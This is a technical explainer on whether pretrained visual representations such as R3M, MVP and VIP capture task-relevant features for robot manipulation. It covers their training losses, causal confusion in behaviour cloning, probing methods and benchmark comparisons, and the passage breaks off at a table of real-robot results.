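# Do pretrained visual representations for robot manipulation encode task-relevant features?

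## What would it mean for an encoder to capture what matters for a task?

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as grasping a cup, opening a drawer, or folding a towel. A robot that does this by sight must turn camera images into movements, commonly with two neural networks. The first, called the encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers. The second, called the policy, is usually much smaller and turns those numbers into the robot's next action. Researchers train the encoder beforehand on other data, typically photographs from the web or videos of people doing chores, and then reuse it for many robot tasks. An encoder trained this way is usually called a pretrained visual representation. Well-known examples from 2022 and 2023 include R3M, MVP, and VIP.

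Robot demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, while pictures and videos are plentiful. If an encoder pretrained on them already captures what matters for handling objects, the policy has little left to learn, and a few dozen demonstrations may be enough. It is hard to determine whether encoders do this, partly because "capturing what matters" can mean several things, and an encoder can meet one definition but fail another.

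### From image to action

An encoder outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, or features. *Real-World Robot Applications of Foundation Models* (Kawaharazuka, Matsushima and colleagues, 2024) describes encoders such as R3M as converting images into lower-dimensional vectors. A typical embedding has one or two thousand numbers, sometimes fewer, compared with about 150,000 in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

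Most of these encoders use one of two designs. One is the ResNet, which consists of convolutional layers that slide small grids of learned weights across the image and record how strongly each spot matches them. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had the layers learn corrections to add to their own input, which made it practical to train networks up to 152 layers deep. Averaging the last layer's responses over all positions gives one vector for the whole image.

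The other design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches (196 for a 224-pixel image and 16-pixel patches), turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers. Each layer updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, with weights that depend on their content. An extra vector, called the summary token, passes through the layers with the patch vectors, and its final state serves as a summary of the image.

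The same encoder can give a policy different kinds of features. *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) distinguishes global features (one vector for the whole image), dense features (a grid of vectors that keeps spatial detail) and slots (vectors that each represent one entity in the scene). A global vector mixes information about a cup with information about the table under it before the policy receives either.

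An encoder is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Fine-tuning also updates the encoder's weights using the robot data. Most comparisons between encoders freeze them, because fine-tuning would make it hard to tell how much of the policy's performance comes from pretraining.

The standard way to train the policy is behaviour cloning. An expert, either a person with a remote control or a scripted program, performs the task a number of times. At every moment t the system records the image, the robot's own joint readings p_t and the expert's action a_t. With z_t for the embedding of the image and π for the policy, training then minimises the average over all recorded moments of

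‖a_t − π(z_t, p_t)‖²

which is the squared distance between what the expert did and what the policy outputs. If the expert moved the gripper 3 cm and the policy outputs 2 cm, that moment adds 1 to the total. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, used exactly this loss with a two-layer policy network, and gave it between 5 and 25 demonstrations on most tasks. Other versions exist. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, list absolute error as another choice for continuous actions and cross-entropy for discrete ones. They also describe the vision-language-action models that have since become common: large policies, built on a model pretrained on images and text, that take an instruction along with the image and output robot actions.

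The loss has no term for objects or for the expert's reasons, so any two combinations of numbers in z_t that predict the expert's action equally well lower the error equally, whatever they represent.

### Where the tests take place

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, because trials are easy to run there and the simulator provides the exact environment state, including the position of every object and the angle of every joint. Six test beds appear repeatedly.

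Franka Kitchen, from *Relay Policy Learning* (2019), places a Franka robot arm in a kitchen with a microwave, four burners, a light switch, a kettle and cabinets. MetaWorld has 50 tasks for a single Sawyer arm, such as closing a door and assembling parts. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced it to study learning across many tasks, and *Meta-World+* (2025) is a standardised revision that scores a method by its mean success rate. Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 joints. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) set four tasks for it: carrying a ball to a target, turning a pen in the fingers, unlatching a door, and hammering in a nail. The original R3M experiments used 12 tasks from these three environments.

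The other three benchmarks are more recent. RoboCasa offers household scenes with everyday objects and 24 basic tasks, and its test scenes differ considerably from its training scenes. SimplerEnv closely copies real laboratory set-ups, so that results in simulation help indicate how the physical robots would perform. Both descriptions come from *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026), which also tests encoders on MetaWorld. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. The suites emphasize spatial reasoning, object understanding, following instructions and long sequences of steps. An extension, LIBERO-plus, varies the same tasks in controlled ways, such as by changing the lighting, background or camera viewpoint.

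### Relevance, defined by the expert's action

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) provides the idea needed to define "what matters" precisely. A scene can be described by separate factors, such as the position of the block and the brightness of the table. Some of these factors cause the expert's action, and the paper calls the rest nuisance variables. We can tell them apart by changing one factor, holding the others fixed, and checking whether the expert acts differently.

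A feature is task-relevant if changing it alone can change the correct action. If a*(s) is the correct action in scene s, a feature is relevant when there are two scenes s and s′ that differ only in that feature and a*(s) ≠ a*(s′). When several actions would work equally well, a*(s) is the set of acceptable actions.

De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In recordings of driving, the light correlates almost perfectly with braking, but switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake. The light is therefore a nuisance feature, while a pedestrian in the road is a relevant one.

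Relevance in this sense depends on the task. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) mentions a user who wants the robot to pay attention to the colour of a coffee machine's indicator light, but that colour is irrelevant to grasping the cup. An encoder trained before the task is chosen can at best preserve properties that tend to matter across many tasks. Relevance also depends on who decides which action is correct. A person may care which way a knife points while the robot carries it, even if the success check only registers where the knife ends up.

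Camera position counts as a nuisance, because moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement of the arm. But the system can't discard viewpoint as it might discard the colour of the wall. When the camera moves, a block falls on different pixels, and working out where the block is takes some knowledge of where the camera is.

### Four claims

Someone who writes that an encoder captures task-relevant features may be making any of these claims:

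1. The information is present. It is possible, by some method or other, to recover the relevant property from the embedding.
2. The information is easy to read out. A simple function of the embedding, such as a weighted sum, recovers it.
3. The trained policy uses it. When the property changes, the robot's action changes as it should.
4. Nuisances are absent or ignored. Either the embedding does not vary with them, or it does and the policy's action stays the same.

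The literature often doesn't distinguish these claims. Nair and colleagues want a representation to contain what physical interaction requires, focus on task-relevant objects and their relationships, and leave out irrelevant details such as backgrounds. This asks for relevant information to be present and irrelevant information to be absent, but "focus" could mean either that the relevant information is easy to read out or that the policy uses it. Their main evidence is task success, which is weak evidence about each claim and not enough to establish any of them.

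Saying that a representation contains task-relevant information is a weak claim, because the raw image already contains everything the camera recorded and no encoder can add to that. A good encoder can put the useful information into a form that a small policy can find with 10 or 25 demonstrations. How easily the information can be extracted is therefore more interesting than whether it is present, but ease depends on the method used to extract it. Information that is easy for a large network to extract may be hard to extract with a small network or a weighted sum.

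Papers disagree more sharply about nuisances such as lighting. Dong and colleagues score an encoder by how well it reveals the full environment state, which they define to include each object's position, orientation, size and material, the robot's joint angles and gripper pose, and the lighting. In *JEPA-VLA*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2026) want an encoder to capture the state of the arm and the objects but discard lighting and background. Revealing the lighting therefore counts in an encoder's favor by the first standard and against it by the second. Both positions are defensible, because lighting information need not harm a policy that can ignore it, but discarding the information ensures that the policy cannot come to depend on it.

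### A block on a table

A toy case shows how far the claims can come apart. Suppose an encoder outputs just two numbers for each picture of a block on a table:

z₁ = 0.1x  and  z₂ = t

Here x is the block's position in centimetres and t is the brightness of the table. The correct action is to move the gripper to x. A policy that computes 10z₁ and ignores z₂ does this perfectly.

Now suppose that during the demonstrations brightness happened to follow t = 0.5x, perhaps because of a window at one end of the table. Behaviour cloning looks for weights w₁ and w₂ such that w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = x in every demonstration. Substituting for z₁ and z₂ and dividing by x leaves

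0.1w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1

This is one equation in two unknowns, so infinitely many policies fit the demonstrations without any error. The correct one, with weights 10 and 0, is among them. Training is unlikely to land on it. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights, or a very slight penalty on large weights, leads to the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂². That solution is proportional to (0.1, 0.5), and dividing by 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26 gives the policy

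0.385z₁ + 1.92z₂

When the block is at 20 cm, z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 10, so the output is 0.77 + 19.23 = 20, which is correct. But 96% of that output comes from the brightness of the table. If someone switches on a lamp and t rises by 2, the gripper goes to 23.8 cm and misses the block. If someone slides the block 10 cm along the table under steady light, the gripper moves less than half a centimetre.

The encoder held the position exactly, and a single multiplication recovers it. The policy relied on the nuisance anyway.

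The encoder is also partly responsible. If it had output z₁ = 10x, the information would be the same and just as easy to read, but the smallest-weight policy would rely almost entirely on z₁, and the lamp would move the gripper by a hundredth of a centimetre. So it matters how prominent a feature is in the embedding, as well as whether a weighted sum can recover it. Rescaling the features only partly helps. The policy network in *R3M* begins with a layer that gives every feature the same spread. After such a layer, a linear policy in this example would rely equally on position and brightness, and the lamp would still move the gripper by 2 cm.

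Dai and colleagues give the general form of the problem. Their robot learns to fetch a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and it may learn to go to the place beside the bowl instead. For a linear policy with correct weights W*, any weights W* + V fit the demonstrations equally well if V times the training inputs is zero. Adding V produces wrong actions once the cup and the bowl no longer move together. For the block, W* is (10, 0) and V is 1.92 times (−5, 1). Both policies would still fit equally well after a thousand more demonstrations by the same window. In this noiseless case, a single demonstration that breaks the pattern t = 0.5x leaves the correct policy as the only perfect fit.

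The toy case proves only that the failure is possible, because real correlations are seldom perfect and real policies are not linear. There is evidence that it happens in practice, though the clearest early cases come from driving. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulator in which some policies also received the car's past path. These policies predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when driving they covered much less distance than policies without the past path (a score of 145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though with a wide spread). Testing on held-out demonstrations did not reveal the problem because those demonstrations contained the same misleading correlation.

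### Which experiments test which claim

| Experiment | Claim it tests | Result for the block policy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for position | Information is present and easy to read | Passes: x = 10z₁ |
| Larger probe for position | Information is present | Passes |
| Probe for brightness | Nuisance is absent from the embedding | Fails: t = z₂ |
| Move the block, keep the light | Policy uses the information | Fails: 10 cm of block, 0.4 cm of gripper |
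| Change the light, keep the block | Policy ignores the nuisance | Fails: gripper moves 3.8 cm |
| Run the policy in scenes like the demonstrations | None by itself | Full success |

A probe is a small model that researchers train on frozen features to predict some property, then test on images it was not trained on. How much the result means depends on the size of the probe and any extra information it is given. Dong and colleagues average the features inside a box drawn around each object and apply a single linear layer, so a good score means the information is easy to extract. Because the box is supplied separately, the score does not show that a policy would find the object without it. Miao and colleagues train a small transformer on the features of the last two frames to predict the state of the arm and the objects. This probe is more powerful, so a good score is better evidence that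 the information is present than that it is easy to extract. They also train probes to predict lighting and background changes on LIBERO-plus, and count a high error as a good sign. A high error is weaker evidence than a low one, since a better probe might have found the information.

Probes are meant to expose reliance on spurious correlations, but they can rely on them too. A linear probe for position trained on images from the window-side demonstrations will arrive at the same weights as the policy, reading position mostly from brightness. It would still score perfectly on similar images. Finding out which feature the probe uses requires images in which position and brightness vary independently.

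To test whether a policy uses a feature, someone has to change that feature alone and run the policy. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) ran an unusually clean experiment of this kind in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, although their simulated robots navigate through houses to a named object and don't handle anything. They repainted surfaces, changed the lighting or swapped objects one at a time, and checked in the simulator that the reachable floor, the starting points and the number of goal objects stayed the same. Replacing the goal object with another of its type shifted the image's colours by only about one grey level out of 256, but the success rate of an agent that had learned its vision from scratch fell from 94% to 58%. New lighting shifted the colours by about five levels, and the same agent still succeeded 95% of the time. The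 amount of visible change is evidently a poor guide to how much a policy depends on what changed. The effects were also not additive. For the same agent, the losses from the separate changes summed to 94 percentage points, but making all the changes together lowered success by 64 points.

A complementary design keeps the scene and the encoder fixed and changes only how the policy reads the features. In *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025) suspect that policies trained on one global vector overfit to irrelevant details such as tabletop texture. They keep the encoder frozen and add a small attention layer that learns how to weight the patches. If the robot then performs better when the scene changes, the patch features must already have contained the information it needed.

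Some disturbances in robustness benchmarks change the movements a task requires, so they don't test only whether a policy ignores nuisances. LIBERO-plus, for example, also varies the initial state, and an arm that starts from a different pose has to move differently. A policy that fails there may have ignored every nuisance but never learned what to do from that pose.

Song and colleagues note that success rate is still the most common measurement in the field. In scenes that resemble the demonstrations, it doesn't distinguish a policy that follows the block from one that follows the brightness of the table. A low success rate is also hard to interpret. The embedding may not contain the block's position, or may encode it in a form that a small policy can't learn to extract from the demonstrations it has. The policy may also have learned to use another feature that predicted the expert's action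 equally well.

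## How are R3M, MVP and VIP trained, and what is each meant to capture?

In the example of the block on the table, the lamp could mislead the policy because the encoder made brightness more prominent than position. What an encoder makes prominent depends largely on its pretraining loss, the number that training reduces. R3M, MVP and VIP all date from 2022 and learned from images of people handling things, but their losses have little in common. Each loss is only a rough guide to what its encoder is likely to keep, because a network may learn more than the loss requires, or less if a shortcut also lowers the loss.

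### R3M: time, captions and small embeddings

R3M is trained on video from Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of footage from wearable cameras. The wearers cook, assemble things and socialise in over 70 locations around the world, and each short clip has a sentence describing what the wearer is doing. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) used the same processed clips for *VIP* and reported about 72,000 of them, with 4.3 million frames in total.

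Nair and colleagues wanted R3M's embedding to capture change over time and semantically relevant features, and to be compact, which was meant to keep backgrounds out. The loss has one part for each of these three goals.

The part for change over time is a contrastive loss, which compares a pair of images that should be similar with pairs that should not. Training picks three frames from one clip in chronological order, with embeddings z_i, z_j and z_k, and one frame from a different clip, with embedding z′. The loss is

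L_time = −log { exp S(z_i, z_j) / [exp S(z_i, z_j) + exp S(z_i, z_k) + exp S(z_i, z′)] }

S is the similarity of two embeddings, which R3M defines as the negative of the distance between them, so it is 0 when they are identical and falls as they move apart. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when frame i is much closer to frame j than to either the later frame k or the frame from the other clip. Training sums this loss over a batch of 16 clips and in practice uses three frames from other clips instead of one.

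Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, one for how far a hand has moved towards a cup and one for which room the video shows. The frames i, j and k have embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0). In the other clip the hand is also at its starting point but the room is different, so z′ is (0, 4). The distances from frame i are then 1, 2 and 4, and the loss is

−log [0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135 + 0.018)] = 0.35

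If we delete the number for the hand, frames i, j and k become identical, and the loss rises to −log [1 / (1 + 1 + 0.018)] = 0.70. If we instead delete only the number for the room, frame i becomes identical to the frame from the other clip, and the loss rises to −log [0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135 + 1)] = 1.41.

In this example, an encoder has a higher loss if it discards the room than if it discards the hand. The numbers are invented, and a real encoder could also tell two clips apart by the objects in them. But the calculation shows a conflict between R3M's aims. Recognising the background is an easy way to tell clips apart, so this loss favours features that a compact representation was supposed to leave out. The background helps less in comparing frames j and k, since frames from the same clip mostly share it. But the camera moves with the wearer, and a gradual turn of the head can distinguish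 near frames from distant ones as well as a moving hand can.

The caption part works with a second network, G, which takes the first frame of a clip, a later frame and a sentence, and outputs a score for how well the change between the two frames fits the sentence. With l for the clip's caption, z_0 for its first frame, and primes for frames from another clip, the loss is

L_caption = −log { exp G(z_0, z_j, l) / [exp G(z_0, z_j, l) + exp G(z_0, z_i, l) + exp G(z′_0, z′_j, l)] }

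The loss falls when the score rises over the course of the clip and when the caption scores higher with its own clip than with another. In the paper's example, "putting the apple on the plate", G can score the end of the clip higher than the middle only if the embedding differs between an apple in the hand and an apple on the plate. A policy that has to place an apple needs the same distinction, but it also needs the plate's position to within a centimetre or so, and the caption gives no coordinates.

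For compactness, Nair and colleagues added two penalties on the size of the embedding z, so that the whole loss is

L = L_time + L_caption + 0.00001 ‖z‖₁ + 0.00001 ‖z‖₂

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the embedding, and ‖z‖₂ is its ordinary length. An L1 penalty tends to push many numbers to zero, which was meant to help a policy that drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated, a common failure of behaviour cloning. The penalties shrink whatever contributes least to the other two losses, whether or not it is background, and with a weight of 0.00001 they don't shrink it by much. For an embedding of 2,000 numbers with an average absolute value of 1, the L1 penalty adds only 0.02 to the loss.

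### Which parts of R3M make a difference?

Nair and colleagues retrained R3M with one component removed at a time and measured the average success rate of policies built on each version. The full R3M reached 62.4%, compared with 60.4% without random cropping of the training videos, 59.4% without the L1 penalty and 53.2% without the captions. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.4 points, so the effects of cropping and the L1 penalty could be chance, but the effect of the captions is too large to be.

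Most of the benefit from captions comes from the Adroit hand tasks, where success fell from 65.0% to 45.6% without them. In Franka Kitchen it fell from 53.1% to 47.2%, and on MetaWorld only from 69.2% to 67.0%. The Adroit average covers just two tasks, turning a pen and moving a ball, but it counts for a third of the overall score. Nair and colleagues suspect that captions help the encoder pick out objects. If so, it's odd that captions helped so little on MetaWorld, where the robot has to find a block, a drawer or a hammer in a new position each time.

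Every retrained version keeps the time-contrastive loss, so the ablation can't show whether that loss helps. A second experiment gives some indirect evidence. It was designed to separate the effect of R3M's loss from that of its data, since any encoder might benefit from Ego4D. Nair and colleagues trained an encoder on the same frames with MoCo, an older method in which the encoder learns to match two altered copies of one image and tell them apart from other images. MoCo uses neither captions nor the order of frames. They also tested MVP, which was trained on Ego4D and other images. The table compares these results with those of the version of R3M without captions.

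| Encoder | Franka Kitchen, success (%) | Adroit, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R3M | 53.1 | 65.0 |
| R3M without captions | 47.2 | 45.6 |
| MoCo on the same Ego4D frames | 42.0 | 54.9 |
| MVP | 27.0 | 51.4 |

Both the data and the loss appear to matter. In Franka Kitchen, MoCo scored 34% when pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled images, and 42% when pretrained on Ego4D. R3M's loss added another 11 points. The MVP row is harder to interpret because MVP differs from R3M in architecture and exact data as well as loss.

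R3M without captions beat MoCo by 5 points in Franka Kitchen but lost to it by 9 on Adroit, so its average over the two was slightly lower (46.4% against 48.5%). On these seven tasks, the time-contrastive loss and the penalties did no better than MoCo, which ignores time, and R3M's lead over MoCo depended on the captions. This is a serious problem for the idea that R3M works because it captures how scenes change.

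Ma and colleagues later reran the 12-task comparison and found a smaller benefit from captions. R3M scored 55.9% with captions and 51.2% without them, while VIP, which uses no captions, scored 53.6%. Three encoders with other pretraining data scored between 41.8% and 45.0%, and Ma and colleagues concluded that the choice of pretraining data may largely determine how well an encoder does in imitation learning. MVP did not score low in every setting. In *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a real arm picked up fruit with 93.8% success using a medium-sized MVP encoder and 31.3% using R3M, though this was a single task with 16 trials per encoder.

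### MVP: filling in the missing patches

MVP stands for masked visual pretraining. *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version, which was trained on about 700,000 images from videos of people cooking and using their hands, without labels or information about the order of the frames. Radosavovic and colleagues then added 2.6 million frames from Ego4D and 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, for a total of 4.5 million images, and enlarged the encoder from 22 million weights to as many as 307 million.

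The training method comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. It hides a random three quarters of an image's 196 patches. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller network called the decoder then receives the encoder's 49 output vectors, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch that marks its position, and predicts the missing pixels. With M for the set of hidden patches, x_m for the true pixel values of patch m and x̂_m for the predicted ones, training minimises

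L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖x̂_m − x_m‖², summed over all m in M

up to a constant factor. After pretraining, only the encoder stays in use, and it receives whole images.

Most of the picture is hidden because a network missing only a few patches could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. With three quarters hidden, it must represent whole objects to some extent. He et al. tested this by training a linear classifier on the frozen features to recognise ImageNet objects. Accuracy was 73.5% for an encoder trained with 75% of patches hidden, and as low as 54.6% for encoders trained with much less hidden.

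Radosavovic and colleagues hope that by learning to predict missing content, the encoder will pick up properties of the visual world that are useful to a robot. Xiao and colleagues concluded from the reconstructed images that the network had learned about colour, shape and what people can do with objects. This evidence is indirect, because a plausible reconstruction depends on both the encoder's patch vectors and the decoder, and an MVP policy receives neither. Its input is the encoder's summary token, and no term of the loss applies to that token directly.

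The loss also gives every hidden patch the same weight. If a mug covers 6 of the 196 patches, about 3% of the loss comes from the mug on average, and the rest comes from the table, the wall and anything else in view. Training therefore favours keeping any information in the visible patches that helps to predict those areas.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the table covers 150 patches, and the block covers one patch and differs from the table by 0.5. If the network misjudges the table's brightness by 0.1, the squared error is 0.01 in each of 150 patches, or 1.5 in total. If it puts the block one patch too far to the left, the error is 0.25 in each of two patches, or 0.5 in total. If it leaves the block out, the error is 0.25 in one patch. Getting the brightness slightly wrong therefore produces three times as much error as misplacing the block and six times as much as omitting it.

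He et al. also describe a version that partly avoids this problem. It rescales each hidden patch to a standard mean and spread before the comparison, which removes overall brightness from the target, but the texture of the tablecloth still counts as much as before. This version gave slightly better features.

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) offers evidence that the imbalance affects what networks learn. The paper splits images into components that account for most of the variation in pixel values and components that account for little. A classifier recognised objects much better from the low-variation components than from the high-variation ones. A network trained to reconstruct images learned the high-variation components first and the ones useful for recognition last. Two things limit how far this applies to MVP. The test was object recognition,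 and a robot also needs coarse information such as where the large shapes are. The paper also notes that masking makes reconstruction a much better way to learn features, an improvement its analysis doesn't fully explain.

### VIP: distance to a goal

Ma and colleagues designed VIP (value-implicit pretraining) to produce an encoder whose embedding distances work as a value function. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from its current situation. If the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, the value is minus the number of steps remaining, with distant steps counting for less. With such an encoder, a robot could compare its current image with a photograph of the finished task, and the embedding distance between them would indicate how much was left to do.

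Learning a value function normally requires a record of the agent's actions, which videos of people don't contain. Ma and colleagues therefore converted the problem of learning to act like the people in the videos into its mathematical dual, an equivalent problem that doesn't involve actions. The conversion assumes that each action has only one possible outcome.

Training takes a random stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal g. Let φ be the encoder, and let d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ be the distance between a frame o and the goal in the embedding. The loss is

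L(φ) = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γ d(o′) − d(o))]

where o₀ is the first frame of the stretch, o and o′ are two consecutive frames from within it, E is an average over many stretches, and γ, the discount factor, is 0.98. This version follows the paper's pseudocode and the restatement by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*. The final equation in the main text of *VIP* has the signs of the two distances in the exponent reversed, apparently by mistake.

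The term with d(o₀) pulls the beginning of the stretch towards its end. The exponential term falls as the earlier frame o moves farther from the goal than the later frame o′, so it spreads the frames out in order. For a perfect value function, the exponent would be zero and each distance would follow from the next:

d(o) = 1 + γ d(o′)

A frame one step before the goal would then be at distance 1, a frame two steps before it at 1 + 0.98 = 1.98, one ten steps before it at 9.1 and one fifty steps before it at 31.8. Ma and colleagues expected this to produce a smooth embedding in which a video moves steadily closer to its goal.

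They tested this by having a planner search a simulated kitchen for movements that would bring the image as close as possible to a goal image. More searching raised the success rate to 44% with VIP's embedding but often lowered it with R3M's, because the planner found positions that were close to the goal in the embedding but not in the kitchen. On 8 of 12 tasks, rewards calculated from VIP's distances also correlated strongly with hand-written rewards, which use the true positions of the arm and the objects. The count of 8 is generous because it includes any task where the correlation was strong from at least one of three camera positions.

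Ma and colleagues also trained an encoder to satisfy the step-by-step equation without pulling together the representations of a video's first and last frames. It guided the planner much less well than VIP when the arm started far from the object. In behaviour cloning, it scored 51.5%, only 2 points below VIP. The smoothness that makes VIP useful for measuring progress seems to matter little for a policy that copies an expert.

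VIP also defines progress loosely. The goal is the last frame of a random stretch of video, whether or not the person had just finished anything. If the stretch ends after someone walks from the cutting board to the fridge, the view of the fridge is the goal, and features that track the walk lower the loss. *LIV*, which trains on videos of people doing kitchen chores, narrows this somewhat by using captions as well as images as goals.

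### The encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on robot policies uses general-purpose encoders with much larger training sets. They fall into families with quite different losses.

In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues trained a network with a billion weights on curated images without captions, then used it to train smaller versions. *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025) describes the core method as giving two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, different crops of the same image. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

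Miao and colleagues argue that this teaches the encoder to give similar outputs for different crops, which could make it less sensitive to where an object is. This is plausible for the summary of the whole image, but less so for the individual patch vectors, because DINOv2 also trains those, using a method called iBOT. *For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (2023) explains that in iBOT the student has to recover the teacher's output for each hidden patch. DINOv2's successor, *DINOv3* (2025), is larger, with 6.7 billion weights, and adds a technique called Gram anchoring that stops the patch vectors from deteriorating during long training.

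SigLIP 2 is trained on captioned images to raise each image's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to other captions. This encourages the encoder to represent what people mention in captions and little else. Encoders trained on captions are known to be weak at locating things within an image, and *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) changed the original SigLIP training recipe partly to improve this.

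V-JEPA 2 learns from video, over a million hours of it. Like MVP, it hides parts of the input, but it predicts the features of the missing parts instead of their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, minimise

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

In this loss, y is the full video, x is the video with patches missing, E is the encoder, and P is a second network that predicts the features of the missing patches, whose locations are in Δ. The target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of E's. The symbol sg means training doesn't adjust the target to make it easier to predict. Without these precautions, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving the same output for every video.

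Assran and colleagues argue that predicting features lets the encoder ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every blade of grass, and focus on things like the path of a moving object. This removes one fault of pixel reconstruction, but predictable details can still be irrelevant to the task. A patterned wall behind the robot is predictable from one frame to the next, so nothing in the loss discourages the encoder from representing it. The encoder may not do so in practice, however. Miao and colleagues' probes recovered less information about lighting and backgrounds from V-JEPA 2 than from DINOv2 or SigLIP.

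### No actions, and no list of relevant objects

None of these losses includes a robot's actions, so none can measure task relevance, which depends on the correct action. V-JEPA 2 comes closest, but it uses actions only after pretraining, when Assran and colleagues train a new network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict each action's effect. The encoder is frozen during this training, so what it represents doesn't change.

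The losses don't specify which objects matter either. The captions used by R3M and SigLIP 2 name some of the objects in a picture, but only those someone found worth mentioning. As a substitute for relevance, R3M's other loss and VIP's use change over time, MVP's uses how many pixels something covers, and V-JEPA 2's uses predictability. These substitutes often coincide with what a robot needs, since hands and the objects they hold move a lot, people mention them, and their paths are fairly predictable.

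A wine glass standing between the gripper and a cup is a harder case. It determines which path the arm should take, but it doesn't move, and the caption "picks up the cup" omits it, a problem Miao and colleagues also raise for obstacles in general. The glass also doesn't affect how many frames remain until the person has the cup. MVP's loss includes the glass, but gives it the same weight as an equally large piece of tablecloth. The training doesn't ensure that any of these encoders represents the glass well, though they may still do so because features learned for other reasons can be useful here too.

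Some of this is unavoidable in an encoder meant for many tasks, because nobody knows during pretraining which objects a later task will involve. Actions are easier to add, and by June 2026 some pretraining methods had begun to use them, as in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026). They can help an encoder learn to represent the wine glass if people in the training data reach around it. They would not have helped with the block by the window, because that policy learned from the correct actions and still came to rely on the brightness of the table.

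## Do these encoders help in unchanged scenes, and does one of them win?

The pretraining losses don't guarantee that an encoder represents the wine glass, so the evidence for these encoders has come mainly from how well robots perform with them. Most tests keep the table, lighting and camera the same as in the demonstrations and vary only where the objects or the arm start. In these tests, a pretrained encoder usually beats one trained only on the demonstrations when there are just a few dozen demonstrations. No pretrained encoder is consistently the best. The ranking changes with the task and with how the policy learns, and in one set of experiments it changed with the random seed.

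### The first claims

In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) reported the boldest early result, that a policy could learn as well from a frozen encoder's features as from the true environment state. They tested behaviour cloning in four simulated settings: the Adroit hand, Franka Kitchen, the DeepMind Control suite (simple walking, reaching and spinning tasks) and navigation through five scanned indoor scenes. The encoders included a ResNet trained on ImageNet labels, MoCo, and CLIP, which is trained to match images to their captions. None of the encoders had been trained on images from the simulators.

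Every pretrained encoder beat both a frozen random network and one trained only on the demonstrations. Used as downloaded, MoCo matched a policy given the true state in navigation, but no encoder did so in the other three settings.

Parisi and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Pretraining on images from the simulators didn't close it, and for the hand, kitchen and DeepMind Control tasks it gave worse results than pretraining on ordinary photographs. The way MoCo alters its training images mattered more. Training on pairs of copies that differed only in cropping gave the best encoder on average, while pairs that differed only in colour gave a much worse one everywhere except DeepMind Control. Training an encoder to ignore colour evidently doesn't make it good for robot control, even though colour is often irrelevant to the task.

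Using features from an earlier layer gave the biggest improvement. In the hand, Franka Kitchen and DeepMind Control tasks, these features matched or beat the true state, while navigation worked better with the last layer. A combination of three layers did well in all four settings and beat the true state in the kitchen tasks. A low score may therefore reflect the choice of layer more than what the network has learned.

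A policy given pictures could outperform one given the exact state because the state, though complete, may be in a form that is hard for a small network to use. Parisi and colleagues point out that the same rotation can be written as three angles or as a four-number quaternion, and that the choice can affect learning. Their result therefore mostly reflects how easily a policy can extract the information it needs.

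R3M then became the baseline for later encoders. Nair and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 62% over their 12 simulated tasks, more than 20 points above learning from scratch and more than 10 above CLIP, MoCo and an encoder trained on ImageNet labels. R3M was best on 11 of the 12 tasks. The absolute success rates are slightly inflated, because Nair and colleagues tested each policy 20 times during training and kept the best result. They did this for every encoder, so it doesn't explain R3M's lead.

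They also took a robot arm into a student's cluttered apartment, gave it 20 demonstrations of each of five chores, and ran 10 trials per chore.

| Chore | R3M, successes out of 10 | CLIP, successes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 8 | 7 |
| Put a face mask in the drawer | 3 | 1 |
| Put lettuce in a pan | 6 | 0 |
| Push a mug to a goal | 7 | 4 |
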